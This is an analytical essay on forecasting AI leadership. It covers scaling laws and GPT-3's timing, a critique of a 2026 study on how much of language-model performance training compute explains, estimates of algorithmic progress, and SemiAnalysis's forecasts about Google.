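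Even with the formula, OpenAI was taking a gamble. Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, and thought that number could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3's training compute fell inside that range. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also treats scaling laws cautiously, as local empirical models whose slope can differ from one regime to another.

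No one knew what abilities a lower loss would bring, either. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether it would improve performance on useful tasks. Branwen, who was sympathetic to scaling, had expected the gains to start shrinking before 100 billion parameters, and he knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively when the new abilities would appear. He thought GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 in nats, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. A forecaster who knew the drop was this small would have had even less reason to expect a model that could learn tasks from examples.

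Neither trend includes a variable for which company would lead. Publishing a scaling study was not a reliable sign that a company would act on it, so the fact that OpenAI had published both trends was not a reliable reason to pick OpenAI. Branwen notes that the Chinese company Baidu had published an important scaling study in 2017, but Baidu did not develop GPT-3.

### What Google had already built

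In January 2020 Google introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. In *Google Gemini Eats The World*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2023) write that Meena was briefly the world's best large language model. They say that it used more than 14 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that GPT-3, a few months later, used more than 4,000 times as much as either GPT-2 or Meena (it isn't clear which).

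The published figures rule out both readings of Patel and Nishball's two ratios. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) gives 1.12 × 10^23 FLOP for Meena and 3.14 × 10^23 for GPT-3, so GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much compute as Meena. If both ratios were relative to GPT-2, GPT-3 would have used nearly 300 times as much as Meena.

The ratios look like parameters multiplied by dataset size. Google had said Meena had 1.7 times GPT-2's capacity and 8.5 times its data, and 1.7 × 8.5 is about 14.5. But compute depends on how many tokens a model processes, including repeats. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), Google's paper on Meena, reports that the model went through its 61 billion tokens 164 times, or about 10 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3.

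To compare either model with GPT-2, one needs to know how often GPT-2 went through its own text. Forty gigabytes is about 9.5 billion tokens, at the ratio of bytes to tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' dataset. The standard approximation C = 6 × N × D then gives these results:

| Passes through GPT-2's text | GPT-2's compute (FLOP) | Meena's compute relative to GPT-2 | GPT-3's compute relative to GPT-2 |
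|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 × 10^19 | 1,300× | 3,700× |
| 14 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 93× | 260× |
| 93 | 8.0 × 10^21 | 14× | 39× |

The ratio for GPT-3 is near 4,000 only if GPT-2 read its training text about once, and the ratio for Meena is 14 only if GPT-2 read that text more than 90 times. The middle row uses the training length that Kaplan and colleagues chose for most of their runs, so it is a more plausible guess than either extreme. Epoch's database also shows that Google was close. Rahman, Owen and You (*Tracking large-scale AI models*, 2024) found that DeepMind's Go programs were the first models above 10^23 FLOP. Meena was next, at a similar scale, and GPT-3 followed later the same year. GPT-2 was below 10^23 FLOP.

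Google and OpenAI differed much more in how they spent their compute. According to Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size, a model with 2.6 billion parameters can't get its loss below about 2.21, however long it trains. Meena's compute, spent on a much larger model and less repetition, could have reached 1.86. GPT-3's larger budget lowers that only to 1.76. By this estimate, spending the compute differently was worth almost four times as much as having 2.8 times more of it. (The comparison is rough, because Google built Meena for conversation and used a different variant of the Transformer.)

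Google also had the hardware to train GPT-3. It trained Meena in 30 days on one TPU-v3 Pod, a cluster of 2,048 of Google's own processor cores. At the same speed, that cluster could have done GPT-3's training computation in 84 days.

Google also built very large networks when it had a use for them. One of them, GShard-600B, was a translation model with 600 billion parameters. But it used only some of its parameters for each token, and Google trained it with about 4% of the compute used for GPT-3.

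At least one senior Google researcher, Noam Shazeer, wanted to go further. According to Patel and Nishball, Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, wrote an internal memo called "MEENA Eats The World", which predicted that language models would become part of daily life and use most of the world's computing power. They say key decision makers mostly ignored the memo or even laughed at it.

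### The argument from conviction

Two essays from 2020 argue that companies other than OpenAI could easily have afforded GPT-3. *Are we in an AI overhang?* (Andy Jones, 2020) cites an estimate of $5 million for the compute and adds perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, and about the same on capital investment, so GPT-3's compute cost about one four-thousandth of one company's annual research budget. Jones calls this an overhang, meaning that people could have built a much more powerful system for some time before anyone realised it was possible.

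Branwen argued that OpenAI's rivals lacked belief in the scaling hypothesis, the idea that simple neural networks become more intelligent as developers give them more compute and data, without a new design for each ability. He thought Google Brain, Google's other main AI laboratory, was too focused on practical products to gamble on this. He believed DeepMind expected to assemble general intelligence from separately invented modules, a bit like the parts of a brain. He thought it would spend heavily on a method that had already worked, as it had with Go, but wouldn't risk the company on making one simple model bigger.

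Branwen names Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei "and others" at OpenAI as the believers in scale. He also quotes Sutskever as saying that neural networks had needed data, compute, and then the conviction that combining the two would work.

The scaling-law paper credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with leading the research and Amodei with guiding it throughout. It also thanks Sutskever, among others, for discussions and feedback. These credits are good evidence that several people at OpenAI took scaling seriously before GPT-3, but they don't show who approved the money or whether someone else would have refused it.

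Branwen was also judging Google from outside, and he qualifies his view with "as far as I can tell". If Patel and Nishball describe Shazeer's memo correctly, Branwen's claim is too broad, because Google had at least one believer in scale, though the people who controlled its budget were not convinced. Moving Sutskever or Amodei to Google might therefore have changed little unless they also got control of enough chips.

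Branwen's essay gives another explanation that depends less on individuals. OpenAI had neither DeepMind's funding nor its headcount, so it had little chance of winning with DeepMind's approach and would be no worse off if scaling failed. It had also created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for larger training runs. Any small laboratory with ambitious goals and access to capital would have had a similar incentive. If that incentive explains most of OpenAI's decision to scale, replacing one or two of its leaders might not have prevented GPT-3, though it might have if seeing the opportunity also took unusual people.

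The two essays led to opposite forecasts about the response. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook within months. Branwen thought few organizations would change their approach, and doubted that an arms race would follow. By 26 October 2020, five months after GPT-3, he could find no new model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and predated GPT-3. (He was counting "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token.)

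According to compute figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by June 2022 DeepMind's Gopher had used 1.7 times GPT-3's compute, Google's LaMDA 1.8 times and Google's PaLM 8 times. Jones was therefore wrong about both how large the next models would be and how soon they would arrive. Some of the obstacles he had considered may partly explain this. GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data center sales, so several projects 100 times larger could have exhausted the supply. But limited chip supply can't explain why nobody quickly built another model of GPT-3's size.

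Branwen had predicted that OpenAI's competitors would not admit their mistake until it was too late to catch up. He was right about the first few months but too pessimistic about the following two years. In a later comment under Jones's essay, he agreed that DeepMind and Google Brain had moved "enormously towards scaling" since May 2020. Forecasters made similar claims about Google's lack of conviction in 2023.

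### How many years early was GPT-3?

The main objection to the argument from conviction is that somebody else would soon have built a similar model. Chips were getting cheaper, and other companies' language models were already growing. In compute alone, GPT-3 also looks like the next step in a series that Google had started. Google's T5, a language model from 2019, used 4.05 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's Meena used 2.8 times as much as T5, and GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much as Meena.

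Branwen's essay also gives the objection some support. He describes a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected AI research to advance once powerful computers became cheap enough for ordinary researchers. The forecast fits the 2012 breakthrough, when a graduate student trained the image-recognition network AlexNet on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. Moravec predicted roughly when the hardware would be affordable without having to name who would use it.

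One can turn the disagreement into a calculation. Suppose the largest run that rivals would fund grows by a factor of g each year, and OpenAI's run is k times larger than what they would fund today. After t years the rivals' limit has grown by g^t. They reach OpenAI's scale when g^t = k, so OpenAI is early by

t = ln(k) / ln(g) years

Most of the debate concerns three values of the growth rate g. If chips get cheaper in line with Moore's law and budgets stay the same, g is 1.41. Epoch AI estimates 5 for frontier language models since 2020, and the trend OpenAI reported in 2018 was roughly 10.

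The value of k depends on what the rivals would have funded. If DeepMind would have spent as much on language as it had on Go, k is about 2. If the rivals would have funded no training run larger than Meena's, k is 2.8. If T5's run is the limit, k is 7.8.

The value is much larger if Google had kept using its compute the way it did on Meena. Kaplan and colleagues' formulas imply that an efficient run would have needed only about 40 petaflop/s-days to match the best loss possible for a model of Meena's size. GPT-3 used 90 times that amount.

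| What rivals would have funded | k | Years early, g = 1.41 | Years early, g = 5 | Years early, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run like AlphaGo Zero | 2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| A run like Meena, spent efficiently | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A run like T5, spent efficiently | 7.8 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| A run like Meena, spent as Google spent it | 90 | 13.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

The first column of results shows that cheaper chips alone would have taken years to close even a small gap. The objection therefore also requires budgets to rise, and executives set budgets. The objection is much stronger at the two faster growth rates, where most of the gaps close within about a year.

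Choosing between those two rates changes the answer by less than half, while raising k from 2 to 90 makes it about six and a half times larger. Published figures can't settle k, because it depends on what rivals would have funded if GPT-3 had never existed. People will choose a small k if they think Google was about to build a large language model, and a large one if they think Google didn't believe in the idea. The formula is useful mainly because it expresses this disagreement about Google's conviction as a difference in k.

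The row with k = 90 rests on the strong assumption that Google would have kept ignoring the advice of Kaplan and colleagues as its budgets grew. They had published that advice four months before GPT-3, and any company could have followed it. On the other hand, Epoch measured its fivefold growth after GPT-3 had shown that scaling worked. Without that example, budgets would probably have risen more slowly, making every estimate in that column too low.

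OpenAI was probably at least half a year early. In October 2020, rivals had known about GPT-3 for five months and still had no dense model a tenth of its size, and they would hardly have been faster without OpenAI's result to learn from. At Epoch's growth rate, a lead of much more than a year would mean that rivals were unwilling to fund even another run like T5, or kept using their compute inefficiently.

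## How much of model performance does training compute explain?

Google had the chips to train a model like GPT-3 but used them for other things, so a forecaster who only counted chips would not have picked OpenAI. One case can't show how often that happens. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of a model's performance comes from training compute and how much from "secret sauce", meaning methods that one developer has and others lack. Its main finding is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. If that were also true of the differences between rival companies, forecasters could name the next leader by checking who has the most computing power.

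### Four sources of performance

Mertens and colleagues measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. Most of their models come from a leaderboard that the company Hugging Face ran for models anyone can download, and they added proprietary models from other lists. They estimated training compute with the standard approximation C = 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For models adapted from an existing one, they generally used the original's token count. The 809 models are not all independent, because 770 of the leaderboard's entries derive from 211 base models.

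They then fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log10(C) + δ + ν + ε

The left-hand side is the score in log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50% and about 1.4 for 80%. The term β × log10(C) is the effect of scale. The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

δ represents shared methods and has the same value for every model released in the same period. There are three periods, the first ending in September 2023 and the last starting in July 2024, so changes in δ reflect what the whole field learned between periods. ν represents each company's own methods, or secret sauce, and has one value per developer for the entire two and a half years.

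The term ε is whatever remains for each model. It could reflect fine-tuning for a particular purpose or a training run that went unusually well. It also includes any improvement in a company's methods over time, because ν is constant over time, and any error in the estimate of a model's compute.

### What a compute factor means

Log-odds are hard to interpret, so Mertens and colleagues convert each company's coefficient into a compute factor, M. This is how many times more compute a developer without that company's methods would need to get the same score. Multiplying compute by M adds β × log10(M) to the log-odds. Setting that equal to ν gives

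M = 10^(ν / β)

For DeepSeek, ν is 0.282, so M = 10^(0.282 / 0.789) = 10^0.36, or about 2.3. For Microsoft, M = 10^(1.407 / 0.789) = 10^1.78, or about 60. Both are relative to a baseline group of small developers. The formula gives these factors for all ten companies:

| Developer | Coefficient ν | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
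| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

For shared methods, the same conversion turns the last period's coefficient of 0.692 into a factor of 7.5 relative to the first period. The middle period's coefficient is 0.702, so by this measure the field had made all of that progress by the middle period.

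The two companies at the top of the table have never led ECI. A company can have a high factor without leading because it may specialise in small models. Developers often train a small model on text that a larger one has written, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that compute estimates usually leave out the larger model. It gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it learned from and used 3% of the compute. It also mentions Microsoft's Phi models as a good example of what synthetic data can do. Some of Microsoft's factor of 60 may therefore come from compute that went into other models. A company can't reach the frontier by learning from a better model if no better model exists.

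Company methods do seem to matter a great deal for small models. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. At first this was Google's Flan-UL2, with 10^23.1 training FLOP, and later it was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, with 10^21.4. Company methods and shared methods contributed about equally to this 50-fold reduction.

### The best model and the differences between models

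The result for the frontier comes from comparing two models. Meta's Llama 2 70B had the best score in the first period, 30.2%, and was trained with 10^23.9 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the best score in the last period, 84.6%, and was trained with 10^27.6 FLOP according to the study's data, about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2 70B.

The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared methods, +0.3 to OpenAI's methods being better than Meta's, and −1.3 to factors specific to the two models. Compute contributed more than the total increase because GPT-4.5 used it unusually inefficiently.

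They also calculate compute's share of each model's score, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the amount of compute one starts counting from. Starting at about 10^18 FLOP, a tiny training run, reproduces both. For GPT-4.5, compute then contributes 0.789 × (27.6 − 18) = 7.6 and the other three terms together contribute 1.0, so compute's share is 88%. Starting at 10^26 FLOP, closer to what a rival might have used, compute's share would be 55%.

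Mertens and colleagues use a Shapley decomposition to estimate how much of the variation in model performance each factor explains. They add the factors to the regression in every possible order and average how much each one improves the fit. Training compute explains 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 from major developers. Company effects explain 14–18% in the main results, and up to 34% when the sample contains only large or only small models from major developers. The regression leaves 47% of the variation across all models unexplained.

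To see why the two kinds of share can differ so much, suppose five companies each train a model with 10^26 FLOP. Compute explains none of the differences between their scores, because they all used the same amount, but none would have scored well without it. The 88% is therefore relevant to forecasting how high the top score will go. Forecasting which company will achieve it requires explaining differences between models, and compute explains much less of those.

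Models differ a lot in compute efficiency, even within one company. Among the ten major developers, after adjusting for company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as a model at the 10th percentile trained with 41 times more compute. If both had the same compute, one could score 65% and the other 35%. On MATH Level 5, a harder mathematics benchmark, the efficiency gap is 186-fold.

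### How much compute did GPT-4.5 use?

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took parameter and token counts for 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones, from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain.

The study's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute is 10^27.6 FLOP, or 4.0 × 10^27. That is 62 times Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10^25. It is also about nine times the largest estimate on Epoch's list, which is 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 3.

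Epoch AI inferred its number from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, so it would be circular to use it as evidence that compute explains those scores. Estimating the compute from hardware and training time avoids this problem. Epoch thinks OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 10^15 operations a second per chip and 30% utilisation, that comes to between 0.9 × 10^26 and 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at 100% utilisation, which nobody achieves, the largest cluster and longest run would give only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP.

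Keeping the study's value of β, one can recalculate how much of the increase from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 came from compute:

| GPT-4.5's compute (FLOP) | Basis | Relative to Llama 2 70B | Share of the increase due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 × 10^27 | LifeArchitect.ai | 5,000× | 115% |
| 2.0 × 10^26 | Chips and days, middle of range | 250× | 75% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores | 80× | 59% |

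Compute is still the largest contributor in every row. But the claim that it explains the entire increase depends on the highest estimate.

Mertens and colleagues ran their own check by dropping all 16 models. The best remaining model in the last period is DeepSeek V3, which scored 73.2% with 10^25.8 FLOP of training compute, and compute contributes +1.5. Their table lists a total increase of 2.5, but the two scores imply 1.8 and the four listed contributions add up to 1.2, so at least one number in the table is misprinted. If the increase is 1.8, compute accounts for about 80% of it, which would support the main result.

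However, the compute figure for DeepSeek V3 is probably wrong too. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Putting all 671 billion into the formula gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the study's number. The correct input is 37 billion, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That would explain why DeepSeek V3 isn't on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. With the lower figure, compute accounts for only about a quarter of the increase. DeepSeek's compute factor of 2.3, the lowest in the table, may be too low for the same reason.

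The 80–90% figure is therefore much less certain than it looks. This doesn't overturn the finding that more compute produces better models, which rests on hundreds of models whose size and data are public.

### Rivals at the same date

Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant in AI without superior access to compute, and that developers who lack it will probably fall behind at the frontier. Their evidence supports this for compute gaps of a thousandfold or more. The gaps between companies competing for first place are much smaller. Of three major models released by such companies in February 2025, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4.5 with 6.4 × 10^25 and Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10^26. By these estimates, Grok 3 used about 14 times as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and GPT-4.5 used less than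 twice as much as Claude.

The 41-fold spread between models makes it possible to estimate how often the model with more compute would win. If the spread follows a bell curve on a log scale, its standard deviation is 0.63, where 1 is a factor of ten. For two companies with equally good methods, the chance that the one with k times more compute gets the higher score is

probability = Φ(log10(k) / (0.63 × √2))

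The spread is probably smaller for flagship models, since companies take more care over them and rarely specialise them for one task. The last column is therefore based on an assumed spread of about sixfold, which is half as wide on the log scale.

| Compute advantage | Chance of a higher score, 41-fold spread | Chance of a higher score, sixfold spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 63% | 75% |
| 10× | 87% | 99% |
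| 100× | 99% | over 99% |
| 5,000× | over 99% | over 99% |

A company with half its rival's compute would still win a quarter to a third of the time, or somewhat more. A tenfold advantage should be nearly decisive. But if Epoch's estimates are right, Grok 3 had a tenfold advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and xAI has never led ECI.

The study's estimates of each company's secret sauce are too imprecise to help forecasters improve on this for the companies that matter most. OpenAI's coefficient is 0.805 with a standard error of 0.692, so the 95% interval for its compute factor runs from 0.2 to about 550. The intervals for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide. All three share part of this uncertainty, because their models are far larger than the baseline group's and any error in β shifts their coefficients in the same direction. The differences between their coefficients could therefore be more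 precise than the standard errors suggest.

The coefficients put xAI ahead of Anthropic by a factor of 1.5 and OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by 1.2, but these gaps are too small to mean anything. Mertens and colleagues normally required more than three models to estimate a company's effect. They made an exception for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic because these companies were well known, so the study probably has very few models from each. With three models apiece and a 41-fold spread in efficiency, the estimates for two equally efficient companies could easily differ by a factor of three by chance.

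The rankings also change with the sample. In the regression on all models, Microsoft is about six times as efficient as OpenAI. When Mertens and colleagues used only large models from major developers, OpenAI was about three times as efficient as Microsoft. The estimated effect of compute is smaller in that sample (β is 0.467), so the regression attributes more of the largest models' scores to the companies that developed them. Overestimates of those models' compute could partly explain the lower β.

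### What the study leaves out

The study excludes reasoning models because their performance also depends on the compute they use while answering, which the data don't cover. Mertens and colleagues report that when they added the ten excluded models, including OpenAI's o1, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, although compute remained the most important factor.

This is a serious limitation for forecasting the leader, because every model that has taken the lead on ECI since September 2024 was a reasoning model. GPT-4.5, the study's best model, never led. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind ECI, gives GPT-4.5 a capability of 2.09, compared with 2.22 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.28 for o1. At the rate of progress measured in the paper, the 0.13-point gap put OpenAI's largest model about three months behind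 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a smaller model that Anthropic released in the same month. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*) that he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a Claude model older than 3.7 Sonnet, and had seen this as "a big disaster".

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 despite a smaller training run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch estimates that reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. That saving is larger than the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and his co-authors found for all shared methods. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the largest training runs were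 growing fivefold a year. Epoch expected companies to return to larger runs once they ran out of easy gains from reasoning.

Another omission makes compute look less important than it is. The regression counts only the final training run, but companies also use compute to test methods. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. GPT-4.5's final run cost at most about $1.2 billion, taking the top of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and price, so at least three quarters of the spending was on other computing. If experiments lead to a better method, the regression attributes the improvement to the company's secret sauce, even though finding the method took compute. A company could therefore have better methods because it has more chips.

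### How fast methods improve

Several other studies separate compute from methods, usually by estimating how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, shared methods improved 7.5-fold from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, or about 3.5-fold a year.

Ho and colleagues get a higher number, with a central estimate that developers needed six times less compute each year to reach the same capability. They compared Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way to estimate how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. They then attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods and data. The result depends heavily on which Llama family they use, and the full range is from a factor of 1 to a factor of 50.

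They estimate that better methods contributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 points that the frontier gained each year, or a little over half. Mertens and his co-authors found that compute explained all of the increase, but the disagreement is largely about how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. With Epoch's figure for that model, methods account for 41% of the increase.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without well-known innovations and measured the compute each version needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and combining them saved less than multiplying their individual gains would suggest. They estimate that all algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 produced a 3,360-fold gain in compute efficiency, or 2.1-fold a year. Thompson is an author of both this study and the one on secret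 sauce, so the two aren't fully independent.

Two changes account for 88% of that gain on a log scale. The first was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the Transformer. The second corrected Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that developers should increase data and parameters in equal proportion, a result known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained.

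Both changes bring larger gains at larger scales. In the experiments, a modern Transformer needed about eight times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to a gain of several hundredfold at 2023 compute budgets, which is a very long extrapolation because their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), gave the Transformer a single 7.2-fold gain, about 20% of the progress over nine years. Gundlach and colleagues put its share at 72%.

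If they are right, compute and methods can't be separated as neatly as the secret-sauce regression assumes, because it gives a method the same compute factor at every scale. If a method helps a company more when it has more chips, some of what the regression attributes to compute comes from the two together. Mertens and colleagues tested for this by letting the effect of compute differ between periods. The estimated effect rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the standard error of the difference was 0.19, so the test was too imprecise to confirm or rule out such an interaction.

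Better data may matter more than better model designs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a September 2026 experiment that combined public model designs and public training texts from each year between 2019 and 2025. With 10^19 FLOP, newer texts gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The experiment used only small models, which benefit more than larger ones from carefully filtered text. It also used only public data, so it doesn't show how much companies' private data differ. But data are a plausible source of advantage for individual developers, since companies can keep them private, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on them.

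After reviewing the earlier estimates, Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year including reasoning techniques, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The last column below converts each rate into the time a company with half the leader's compute would need to reach the leader's current level through better methods alone. For a yearly gain of g, this time is 12 × ln(2) / ln(g) months.

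| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Months to make up for half the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Public designs and data, small models | 1.57× | 18 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 11 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods only | about 3.5× | 7 |
| Ho and colleagues | All methods and data at the frontier | 6× | 5 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including reasoning | 10× | 4 |

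The studies agree that methods improve every year, but a twofold advantage in compute could be worth between four months and a year and a half of progress in methods. These rates may not continue. Gundlach and colleagues show that if a method helps more at larger scale, progress can look exponential when measured against an LSTM and be zero when measured against a recent Transformer. In that case, a company with fewer chips can't count on next year's methods to make up the difference.

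The column also assumes that the company with less compute gets new methods as soon as the leader does. If the leader keeps them secret, the count of months starts only once that company has copied them or found its own methods.

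## Two opposite forecasts about Google, 2023 and 2026

Google held the ECI record on only 45 of the 1,269 days between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and in 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis described it as the most compute-rich company in the world. If computing power alone decided who leads, Google should have led for much of that period.

SemiAnalysis made two opposite forecasts about Google. In August 2023 it counted chips and concluded that Google would soon train models with several times GPT-4's compute. In August 2026 it looked at who was leaving Google and how the company was run, and concluded that Google would not have the best model again. Dylan Patel co-wrote both articles. The firm sells investors data on chip shipments and AI revenue, so it knows more about hardware than most forecasters, but it benefits when its conclusions attract attention.

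### Counting chips in 2023

On 28 August 2023 Patel and Nishball predicted that Google would exceed GPT-4's pre-training compute fivefold before the end of the year. They had compared how many advanced chips OpenAI and Google would add each quarter, using assumptions that favoured OpenAI. They assumed OpenAI's total number of chips would quadruple over two years, but they counted only Google's newest TPUs and ignored the chips it already had.

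Patel and Nishball's article also contains a forecast for the end of 2024, which exists in two versions. The current text says Google had a clear path to 20 times GPT-4's compute, while an undated excerpt reposted on the Lifeboat Foundation's website says 100 times. People who repost an excerpt rarely change its numbers, so SemiAnalysis probably published 100 first and lowered it later, but proving this would require a dated copy of the early text.

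The two numbers are very different forecasts. If training compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, as in Epoch AI's trend for frontier language models, it reaches each multiple on these dates:

| Multiple of GPT-4's compute | SemiAnalysis's date for Google | Date on the fivefold trend |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | End of 2023 | March 2024 |
| 20× | End of 2024 | January 2025 |
| 100× (reposted version) | End of 2024 | January 2026 |

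The forecasts of 5 and 20 put Google slightly ahead of the industry's trend. The forecast of 100 put it a year ahead.

Patel and Nishball also wondered whether Google had "the stomach" to release such models without restricting them too much or protecting its existing business.

Others doubted the reasoning from chips itself. Harrison Dupré reports in *OpenAI Rages at Report That Google’s New AI Crushes GPT-4* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mocked the SemiAnalysis article's chart as Google's internal marketing material. Patel replied that the data came from a Google supplier and that SemiAnalysis had made the chart. A commenter on the forum Hacker News objected that data quality and the training process matter too, and wanted to see Gemini beat GPT-4 before believing the forecast.

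### Google passed GPT-4's compute but not its score

Neither OpenAI nor Google has published its training compute, but Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models. By these estimates, Gemini Ultra used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4, about half the multiple SemiAnalysis had predicted.

Patel and Nishball could object that they meant Google's overall pace, since they also wrote that Google had already begun training Gemini's successor. The combined compute of several training runs might reach five times GPT-4's, but nobody outside Google could check that version of the forecast.

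The forecast for 2024 of 20 times GPT-4's compute was close to what the industry achieved, but xAI reached that level instead of Google. Epoch estimates that Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, used about 22 times GPT-4's compute, which is the most of any model on its list but still far below 100 times. The fivefold trend is fitted partly to models like Grok 3, so the match is not independent evidence for the trend.

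Google announced Gemini in December 2023. The Verge's *Google launches Gemini, the AI model it hopes will take down GPT-4* (2023) reports that Google compared Gemini with GPT-4 on 32 benchmarks and claimed to be ahead on 30. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the lead substantial, while The Verge said most of the results were very close. Gemini's clearest advantage was in video and audio.

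At the growth rates of that period, 2.4 times the compute should have raised a model's ECI score by up to about three points. Yet it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, not a Google model, that ended GPT-4's long run at the top in early 2024. This suggests that Google got less capability from its compute than OpenAI had, as the Hacker News commenter had warned it might.

The doubt about Google's willingness to release its models was partly justified at first. Google put the mid-sized Gemini Pro into its chatbot Bard on the day of the announcement, but it held Ultra back until 2024. This delay of a few months is weak evidence of timidity, though, because Ultra may have needed more testing.

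### Nineteen months to the first record

In April 2023, before SemiAnalysis published its forecast, Google made its largest organisational change by merging its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind under Hassabis. Researchers who had worked on separate models, with separate claims on Google's chips, now worked together on Gemini.

Google took its first ECI record on 25 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 23 months after the merger and 19 months after the forecast. OpenAI took the record back after 22 days.

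Gemini 2.5 Pro was a reasoning model, like every other ECI leader since September 2024. Google therefore reached first place after adopting a technique that OpenAI had introduced, not simply by training a larger GPT-4. Patel and Nishball correctly identified a company with the resources to catch up, but they did not foresee the method. They also gave no date for Google to have the best model. A reader who took their compute forecast as a leadership forecast would have expected Google to lead more than a year before it did.

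In November 2025 Google led on all three yardsticks. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) put the model three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on the firm's index, which Google led for the first time. The model came first on five of the index's ten evaluations. Artificial Analysis thought it might be much larger than its rivals, because it did especially well on a test of factual recall, which tends to improve with model size. If so, Google's hardware had finally contributed to a lead in the way SemiAnalysis had expected.

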